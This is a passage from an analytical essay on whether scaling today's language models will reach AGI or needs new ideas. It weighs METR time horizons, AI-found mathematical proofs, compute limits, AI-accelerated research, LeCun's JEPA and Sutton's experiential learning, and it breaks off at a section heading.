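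The hours are also measured on tasks that METR describes as "cleaner" than real jobs. Models did less well on the tasks in its November update that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projections are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam's critics reply that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, and that the index behind the projections may be a poor one. Measurement error is unlikely to explain all of a gap that size. The dates in the table are therefore best read as dates for well-specified tasks, not for when a model could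 hold down a job.

### Old weaknesses and new models

Critics of language models have often pointed to particular failures, several of which have since disappeared. The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months, partly because of a better harness. On a long-context test with eight target passages hidden in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, OpenAI reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, the next generation. The score on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work at the command line, rose from 22.4% to 64.6%.

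Other scores in the same release hardly moved. Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench, compared with Sol's 59.9%, and 49.3% on a medicinal chemistry test, up from 47.4%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories have targeted and where software can check the answer. This pattern is consistent with a method that works extremely well where it applies, but it is weaker evidence that the method applies everywhere.

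The claim that the foundation hasn't changed is also partly an inference, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's network. The open-weight models are better evidence, since they have also improved quickly and are still transformers.

### New mathematics

Several mathematical results from 2026 are evidence that language models can produce original ideas on their own. Some critics deny this, though they accept that the models are useful. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs a startup, told Transformer that a language model can recombine what it has stored but can't generate truly new ideas alone.

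In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about when polynomial maps can be reversed, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the example is very quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. No earlier text contained either answer, so the models can't have been recalling them.

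OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation, bears more directly on originality. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The most famous of the results had a good deal of human help. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced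 me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an outside mathematician's checks confirmed both versions.

Astra's own published results are more incremental. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and OpenAI says Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. Astra also improved a term in a bound on unusually large prime gaps that had stood for more than 80 years.

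This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models only rearrange what they have read, unless most of what mathematicians do is also rearranging. But people had posed all of the famous problems, and a model or a computer can check a proof as it goes, so the results don't show that a model can tell which questions are worth asking. Some of the systems involved are also internal, and it is unknown how much their design has in common with that of the public models.

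### Chips, power, data and price

Training has steeply diminishing returns, so the argument depends on computing power continuing to grow by large factors. Such growth eventually reaches physical limits.

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts of electricity. A hundred times as many would draw 15 gigawatts, about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. On these numbers, a tenfold increase looks feasible, but a hundredfold increase would be a national infrastructure project unless chips became much more efficient.

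Chips may run short before power does. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Memory is scarce worldwide. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). If AI's share doubled, it would use all of that capacity, and further growth would have to wait for new factories.

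Data is a softer limit. Beam's developers repeated text in pretraining, which suggests that good text is no longer plentiful. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because the model generates its own attempts. But it needs suitable tasks, and Beam's developers discarded most of the tasks in their pool. Good tasks then become the scarce resource, and they are easy to produce in programming but much harder in, say, management.

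However, costs are falling. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop that is much faster than the average. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost $342 per game. At the average rate, the same result would cost about $26 per game in a year and $2 in two.

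A company that can run a model with last year's abilities at a thirteenth of the price can afford many more copies, longer reasoning and more practice attempts in training. But Epoch AI's figure measures the price of abilities that already exist, and the first model to reach a new level may still cost more than the one before it.

### AI research done by AI

Supporters expect AI itself to relieve some of these limits by finding better algorithms and designing better training. It already speeds up some research. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task on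 which progress is easy to measure.

Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because experiments also take time. Suppose an advance takes equal amounts of time in human work and in waiting for experiments. Doing the human work ten times faster would speed up the whole process by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and even instant work would only double the pace. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on whether experiments are the bottleneck.

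METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises its findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz finds the conclusion unsurprising but grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one jump.

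In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration into an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7. They then estimate when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Each method assumes that a short recent trend will continue, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Reaching this milestone also would not necessarily show that the current paradigm is enough, because an AI that could replace the researchers might also develop a successor to the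 transformer.

### If scaling stalls

Astral Codex Ten responds to people who think that scaling will fail by applying Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting *t* more. The transformer is nine years old. If the wait for the next idea of that importance follows the rule, there is a 50% chance that the idea comes within nine years and a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which the blog dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. Even someone who believes that AGI needs such an idea should therefore take seriously the possibility that it will arrive soon.

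The numbers are uncertain, because each rests on a single past event and on a judgement about how deep the change has to be. The argument also supports short timelines rather than the current paradigm, and would hold even if the paradigm failed. The blog's more relevant claim is that leading laboratories won't risk a new approach while scaling keeps producing gains. If the gains stopped, they would try the proposals they already have, with enormous amounts of computing power available. Scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and wouldn't need repeating. This is plausible for a design that runs well on chips built for large matrix multiplications. A design that doesn't would need new hardware first, and could take much longer to catch up.

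## The view that one or two ideas are missing

Demis Hassabis gives even odds that the current paradigm is enough or that it needs an addition. People who expect an addition think human-level AGI will keep most of today's components, including a large pretrained network, but will also need something nobody has built yet. They disagree about what that is, and their estimates of how long it will take range from two to twenty years.

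### Four lists of missing abilities

In Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from April 2026, Hassabis was "pretty sure" that AGI's final architecture would include the present components, and could not imagine them being a dead end. He wanted systems to perform more consistently, and listed long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and continual learning as unsolved. Continual learning means gaining lasting skills and knowledge after release without losing what the model already had. In another interview, with Big Technology, he suggested a context window that stores only the important things, as the brain does.

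Hassabis's forecast has shortened quickly. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October two to three. He sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He may now expect to find the missing ideas sooner, or he may think they are less necessary. The article cites progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one reason for the change, but this does little to show which explanation is right.

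Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), sees a deeper gap in how models generalize. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the age of research has now returned, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

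Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that companies make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind.

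Evolution might explain why people learn to see and walk so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for this explanation, so Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning, which a machine could in principle share. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as spatial reasoning. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make people harder to match.

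One improvement he expects is wider use of value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, and only after the attempt is over. If *V*(*s*) is the expected final reward from situation *s*, a value function can give each step its own credit:

creditₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose a value function's estimate of an agent's chance of success falls from 40% to 10% when the agent chooses a poor approach. That choice immediately gets a credit of −0.3, even if the agent has another thousand steps to go. Over a whole attempt, the credits add up to the final reward minus the starting estimate, so the value function mainly distributes the reward more precisely across the steps. Sutskever accordingly thinks that models could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He considers generalisation the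 more fundamental problem.

Within days of the interview, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His view is therefore compatible with the rising time horizons METR has measured, which makes it harder to test. The evidence since then is mixed. Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn unfamiliar games, which is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that models generalise badly. But it barely improved on its predecessor in the life sciences while making large gains elsewhere, as one would expect if skills transfer poorly beyond the tasks developers train models on.

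SSI has not yet provided a test of its own. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a deal to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold, and quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI's model could update its weights while reading a document, and an investor's prediction that it would launch soon. By 25 November, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In the interview with Patel, Sutskever forecast that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

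Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, gave Patel a longer list in October 2025. He said agents were not intelligent enough, handled inputs other than text poorly, could not use computers well and did not remember what people told them. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade. He also criticised reinforcement learning for rewarding every step of a successful attempt, including the mistaken ones. Parts of this list were soon out of date. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had begun to work the previous December, and Astra now does well on a demanding test of computer use. His criticism that agents lack continual learning still largely holds, because released models normally have fixed weights.

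Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company in January 2026, argued on the podcast Unsupervised Learning that when a model fails, it has no good way to revise what it knows. GRPO has this weakness when every attempt at a problem fails. Tworek said he would not call a system AGI until it could get itself unstuck. He also doubts that the transformer is the last architecture, and *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) quotes him as "pretty sure it isn't". That is a separate doubt, since a new architecture might be faster and still learn nothing from failure.

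| What is missing | Who names it |
|---|---|
| Lasting learning from experience | Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy, Tworek (especially from failure) |
| Consistent or robust performance | Hassabis, Sutskever |
| Better memory | Hassabis, Karpathy |
| Long-term reasoning and planning | Hassabis |
| Learning from few examples | Sutskever |
| Computer use and inputs other than text | Karpathy |
| A successor to the transformer | Tworek |

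All four want models to keep learning, but their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be. They follow the same debates, and Patel, who interviewed two of them, is a well-known advocate of continual learning. They also mean different things by it. Hassabis suggests a more selective context window, which might not require changing the weights. Sutskever imagines releasing a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, which would probably require a new way of training.

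According to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, some researchers also felt that something was missing around the release of GPT-4. Reasoning models and tool use followed. Those researchers were right by the standards of 2023, but the additions kept the transformer and pretraining, so they now count as part of the current paradigm. If continual learning is added in the same way, it will fit both the view that an idea was missing and the view that the current paradigm was enough.

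### OpenAI hires an author of the transformer

The Information (2026) reported on 17 June that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Google had brought him and a team of his researchers back less than two years earlier in a $2.7 billion deal, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*, and at OpenAI he leads research on architecture. The publication *Transformer* suggests that the architecture seems less certain to last if even Shazeer is looking beyond his own invention.

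The hire shows that OpenAI thinks architecture is worth a very expensive researcher's time, despite Brockman's remark that it is a matter of details. It isn't evidence that transformers have failed. Shazeer's job includes evolving the transformer as well as designing new architectures, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026). Much of his best-known work since 2017 has made transformers cheaper, for example by letting attention heads share keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache. A company that spends billions on computing has good reason to pay for modest savings like these, whether or not it expects a new paradigm. OpenAI also released Astra less than three months after the news.

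Google DeepMind also splits its effort. Hassabis has said that about half goes into scaling and half into innovation, which matches the odds he gives.

### How large an idea, and how soon?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten made his Lindy's law argument in May 2026 to answer people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and today's language models will share. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. The missing idea would then branch off from a fairly recent point, and its size suggests how long the wait for AGI might be.

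The law follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the wait between two advances. If *a* years have passed and *T* remain, the fraction of the wait that has passed, *a*/(*a* + *T*), is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the next advance has arrived therefore reaches 25% after another *a*/3 years and 50% after another *a* years. Alexander does this calculation for the transformer and deep learning, and the other rows below apply the same rule to the rest of his dated list.

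| Past advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-time reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

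The wait depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. If continual learning needs an idea about as big as inference-time reasoning, the wait could be too short to change anyone's forecast much. The better method of learning that Sutskever has in mind sounds at least as big as the transformer.

The estimate also depends on which advances one counts. Suppose that advances at least as large as the transformer arrive at random, with an average gap of *m* years. The 25% point is then −*m* ln 0.75, or about 0.29*m*. Alexander's list has three such advances since 1967, with gaps of 43 and 7 years, so *m* is 25 and the 25% point is about seven years away instead of three. He leaves out backpropagation, the method of calculating how each weight affects the error, which became popular in 1986. Adding this one debatable entry lowers *m* to about 17 and moves the 25% point to five years away.

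An idea's importance may not be clear at first. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever agreed that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it as tests with increasing computing power confirmed its value. The next idea as important as the transformer may already be in a paper that few people have noticed.

Alexander concedes that easy discoveries come first, but thinks growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out. He expects help from AI to shorten the wait further, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound. Sutskever gives a reason to doubt that the extra researchers help this much. He says scaling was so successful that everyone started doing the same thing, and that there are now more companies than ideas. A field can grow quickly without searching more widely if most newcomers work on the same approach.

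A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when *some* advance of a given size will arrive, which might not be the one AGI needs. An idea as important as the transformer could make models ten times cheaper and leave continual learning unsolved. The wait would also be much longer if AGI needed two ideas. If suitable ideas arrived at random every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within three years would be 28%, but the chance of two would be about 4%. Alexander's argument does defeat the claim that needing a new paradigm makes AGI remote, but his 25% is too fragile to use as a forecast.

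Sutskever's account of past research partly supports Alexander's expectation that laboratories would scale up a new method quickly. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which Sutskever estimates equal about two of today's, so demonstrating a good idea can take little compute. Patel objected that a company with 50 promising ideas can't tell which is the next transformer without testing them at larger scales.

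Recent experience suggests that the delay depends on how much of the existing system the new method replaces. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Both companies could start from a pretrained transformer. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that reinforcement learning can't turn an imitator into a continual learner, and that a continual learner would need different training from the start. If so, developers could reuse their chips but would have to train new weights. The final training run might still take only a couple of months, as Beam's did. But developers would first have to learn how to make the new method stable, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

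### Could AI find the missing idea?

Some people who think a new paradigm is necessary expect AI to discover it, according to the publication Transformer. Automated search has already improved neural networks. In 2021 a team at Google that included Shazeer used an evolutionary algorithm to alter the program that defines a transformer, keeping the variants that learned best. The most useful changes were small. One squared the output of a simple function in the feed-forward step, and another blended each query, key and value with those of the preceding few tokens. The resulting model, Primer, was still a transformer, but at 500 million parameters it needed about a quarter as much computation to train as the standard design.

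Language models can now propose the changes themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has a model rewrite code and uses automatic tests to decide which versions to keep. It made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training code of his small language model, nanochat. It tried roughly 700 changes, about 20 of which helped. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent found that attention was spread too evenly and corrected settings that Karpathy had neglected to tune. He had missed these problems despite working on the code for a long time, but he did not consider the results groundbreaking research.

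All three searches had a reliable score that took little compute to measure, either the loss of a small model or the speed of a program. The missing abilities don't yet have such a score. A network designed to learn for months might look worse than a transformer after an hour of training, and a search that keeps the best performer at that point would discard it. To search for continual learning, researchers would need a quick test that predicts performance over months. With such a test, AI might well find something new. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contained a completely new construction, so AI isn't limited to minor adjustments when it has a precise goal.

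Choosing a research goal is a different skill from pursuing one. An OpenAI researcher rated GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research, according to a July headline in The Information, but interns mostly work on questions that someone else has chosen. The METR pilot that found a 1.8-fold speed-up also gave participants a fixed task. AI's contribution to the speed of research at Anthropic is broader evidence, but people could still be choosing the directions there while AI does more of the work. An AI that lacked continual learning could still help discover it, because researchers and written notes can carry lessons from one experiment to the next.

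## The view that a different foundation is needed

Developers could add continual learning to a pretrained language model and keep the rest, but some prominent researchers think the language model itself is the wrong place to start. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", according to Transformer. He was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

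LeCun wants to change what a network learns to predict. Richard Sutton and David Silver want machines to learn from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing. Gary Marcus and Yuan Cao want to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. By late 2026 none of them had built a general-purpose rival to the leading language models, so their case depends mostly on arguments about what those models can't do and on results in narrower settings.

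### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models build an answer one token at a time. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) attributes to him and others the view that they are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". If every step has an independent chance *e* of an error, and no error can be undone, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is

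P(n) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per step, a 100-step task succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The same formula is also a simple explanation for METR's rising time horizons, so it doesn't by itself imply a ceiling.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that every token is equally risky. It proposes that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, which gives

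P = (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for *k* key tokens out of *n*. This helps only if *k* grows more slowly than the answer does. In the original example, the model makes one error per 100 steps on average. If all of that risk fell on five key steps, each would fail 20% of the time, and all five would succeed only 33% of the time, slightly less often than before.

Errors also aren't independent, and this can make things worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model is more likely to make a mistake when its context already contains its own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes the effect with a rough formula for the error rate at step *t*:

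qₜ ≈ q₀(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here *q*₀ is the error rate with a clean history and *c* is the strength of the effect. If both are 1%, the error rate reaches 2.7% by step 100, and the expected number of errors over those 100 steps is 1.7, compared with 1 without the effect. These values are illustrative, because the paper doesn't estimate *c* from data.

Checking has a larger effect in the other direction, because a mistake is no longer final. Suppose a checker catches a share *d* of errors and never rejects a correct step, and the model retries whatever the checker rejects. The error rate that remains is

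e′ = e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

If each step has a 1% chance of error (*e*) and a check catches 90% of errors (*d*), the error rate after checking (*e*′) is about 0.1%. A 100-step task then succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. But a 1,000-step task succeeds only 36% of the time, because with a check of fixed quality the success rate still falls as tasks get longer, only more slowly.

Longer tasks need better checks, but the extra work can be modest. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and samples answers to each until one answer is *k* votes ahead. If the samples are independent, each is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong ones agree, the right answer wins with probability

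1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When *p* is 99%, a lead of two votes is enough to finish 100 steps 99% of the time, and a lead of four is enough for a million steps. MAKER completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of just over a million moves without an error.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) attributes MAKER's success on that puzzle to extreme decomposition as well as to voting, but most work doesn't divide into a million small questions whose answers can be compared. Voting also fails when a model usually makes the same mistake at a certain step, because more votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win.

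Models are less dependable when they check their own work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error, locating it and fixing it, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix without outside help. Coding agents get that help from tests, and mathematical agents get it from proof checkers. Agents now complete tasks that take people many hours, which would be almost impossible if 1% of their tokens introduced errors they couldn't recover from. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't establish a general limit on language models, but it remains a reason to worry about long tasks that can't be checked by anything outside the model.

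### Predicting a representation instead of the data

LeCun proposes the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which is motivated by a difference between text and video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is a finite list. No such list exists for the next second of a video, and most of what happens in it, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and unimportant. A network that predicts pixels spends much of its capacity on these details. If a ball might roll left or right, the network may predict a blur of the two outcomes.

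A JEPA predicts a summary of the missing content. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), who include LeCun, train two networks together to

minimise ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here *y* is a video and *x* is the same video with some patches removed. The encoder *E* turns each remaining patch into a vector. The predictor *P* uses those vectors, and markers Δ showing where the gaps are, to predict the vectors for the missing patches. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between these predictions and the targets.

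The targets come from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of *E*'s. Without some precaution, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every patch the same vector, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. The slow copy helps prevent this, as does sg ("stop gradient"), which keeps the training algorithm from adjusting the targets to fit the predictions.

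Because a JEPA is free to discard detail, the main uncertainty is whether it will keep what a planner later needs. A language model's loss compares its prediction with real text, so the data fixes the target. A JEPA helps to create its own target, and nothing in its loss guarantees that the target will retain the necessary information. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that Randall Balestriero, who has built such models with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information is useful.

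Both networks in V-JEPA 2 are transformers, so JEPA keeps the architecture of the current paradigm. Its training differs, because it predicts representations rather than data and can plan without reinforcement learning. It falls outside the paradigm as defined so far, but most of its parts would be familiar to an engineer.

### A robot that simulates its next move

Assran and colleagues pretrained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The new predictor also receives the arm's position and next movement, so it can predict the result of an action. They call the combined system V-JEPA 2-AC.

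To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture as *z*_goal and the current camera image as *z*_now, then searches for the actions *a*₁ to *a*_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z_now) − z_goal‖₁

where *s* is the arm's current position. In one experiment, the system planned a single action ahead. It sampled 800 possible movements, simulated each one, and used the best to choose where to sample next. After ten rounds it carried out the chosen movement, looked at the new camera image and started again. Looking again after every action keeps small prediction errors from building up, much as a test result does for a coding agent.

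The researchers tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, after training Octo further on the full robot dataset from which their 62 hours came.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
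| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The advantage over Octo is large, but the scores are hard to interpret as measures of skill. The robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at only grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp. One possible reason is that for pick-and-place the researchers also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so a person had already divided the task into stages.

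A second comparison, between V-JEPA 2-AC and Nvidia's video-generation model Cosmos, tests LeCun's argument more directly. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action using 80 samples per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds using 800, or about 1/150 of the computing time per simulated action. In the same laboratory, Cosmos never completed pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. Planning does seem to take much less computing when a model predicts representations. But Cosmos is also several times larger, and the researchers had to adapt it for robot control themselves, apparently for the first time.

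V-JEPA 2-AC has not been shown to plan far ahead. Its predictions become less accurate as it simulates more steps, so LeCun's alternative to language models also has a compounding-error problem. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, and ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion sequences to search. The system was also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they found one that worked.

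It's also unclear whether a useful world model has to be trained this way. Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, says in the Huxiu article that Dreamer 4 learns to reconstruct pixels but still makes its predictions in an abstract space. It learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then trained inside its own model of the game and learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. This task is much longer than moving a cup, although a video game is easier to simulate than a kitchen.

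LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from his circle in May gave a proof supporting JEPA's training target but showed that current models are brittle. As of August, V-JEPA 2 was still the fullest public demonstration of the approach. In September, Michael Rabbat, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2* who now works at AMI, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

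Parts of the programme can also fit inside current systems. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined model was among the best of its size at answering questions about videos. LeCun regards a world model as one essential part of an intelligent system. If JEPA succeeds, it could become the vision component of a language model.

### Learning from experience

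Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, objects to training on a fixed collection of data, which LeCun would keep. In July 2026 he and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed "fundamentally new ideas" (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026).

The argument rests on what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent has learned is therefore an approximation that it must keep correcting. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their target as a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He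 also thinks ideas from his continual backpropagation algorithm can stop networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* outlines how the agent would work. Every component learns continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also adjusts. The agent builds up its abstractions in five steps. A household robot, for example, might proceed as follows:

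1. It constructs a feature of its surroundings that seems useful, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of changing that feature, in this case opening the door.
3. It learns an "option", a way of behaving that completes the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what usually happens when it uses the option.
5. It uses the model in planning, so that "open the door" counts as one step instead of hundreds of small movements.

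This would address the problem that limits V-JEPA 2-AC, because a plan made of large steps is much shorter and quicker to find. The difficult part is the first step, constructing features, because an agent could construct any number of them and has to find the few worth learning about.

Silver, who studied under Sutton and led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, who invested in the company, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience in a world built to teach it, without pretraining. Relying on a built world conflicts with Sutton's view that the real world is too complex for any simulator.

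### AlphaZero, and rewards outside games

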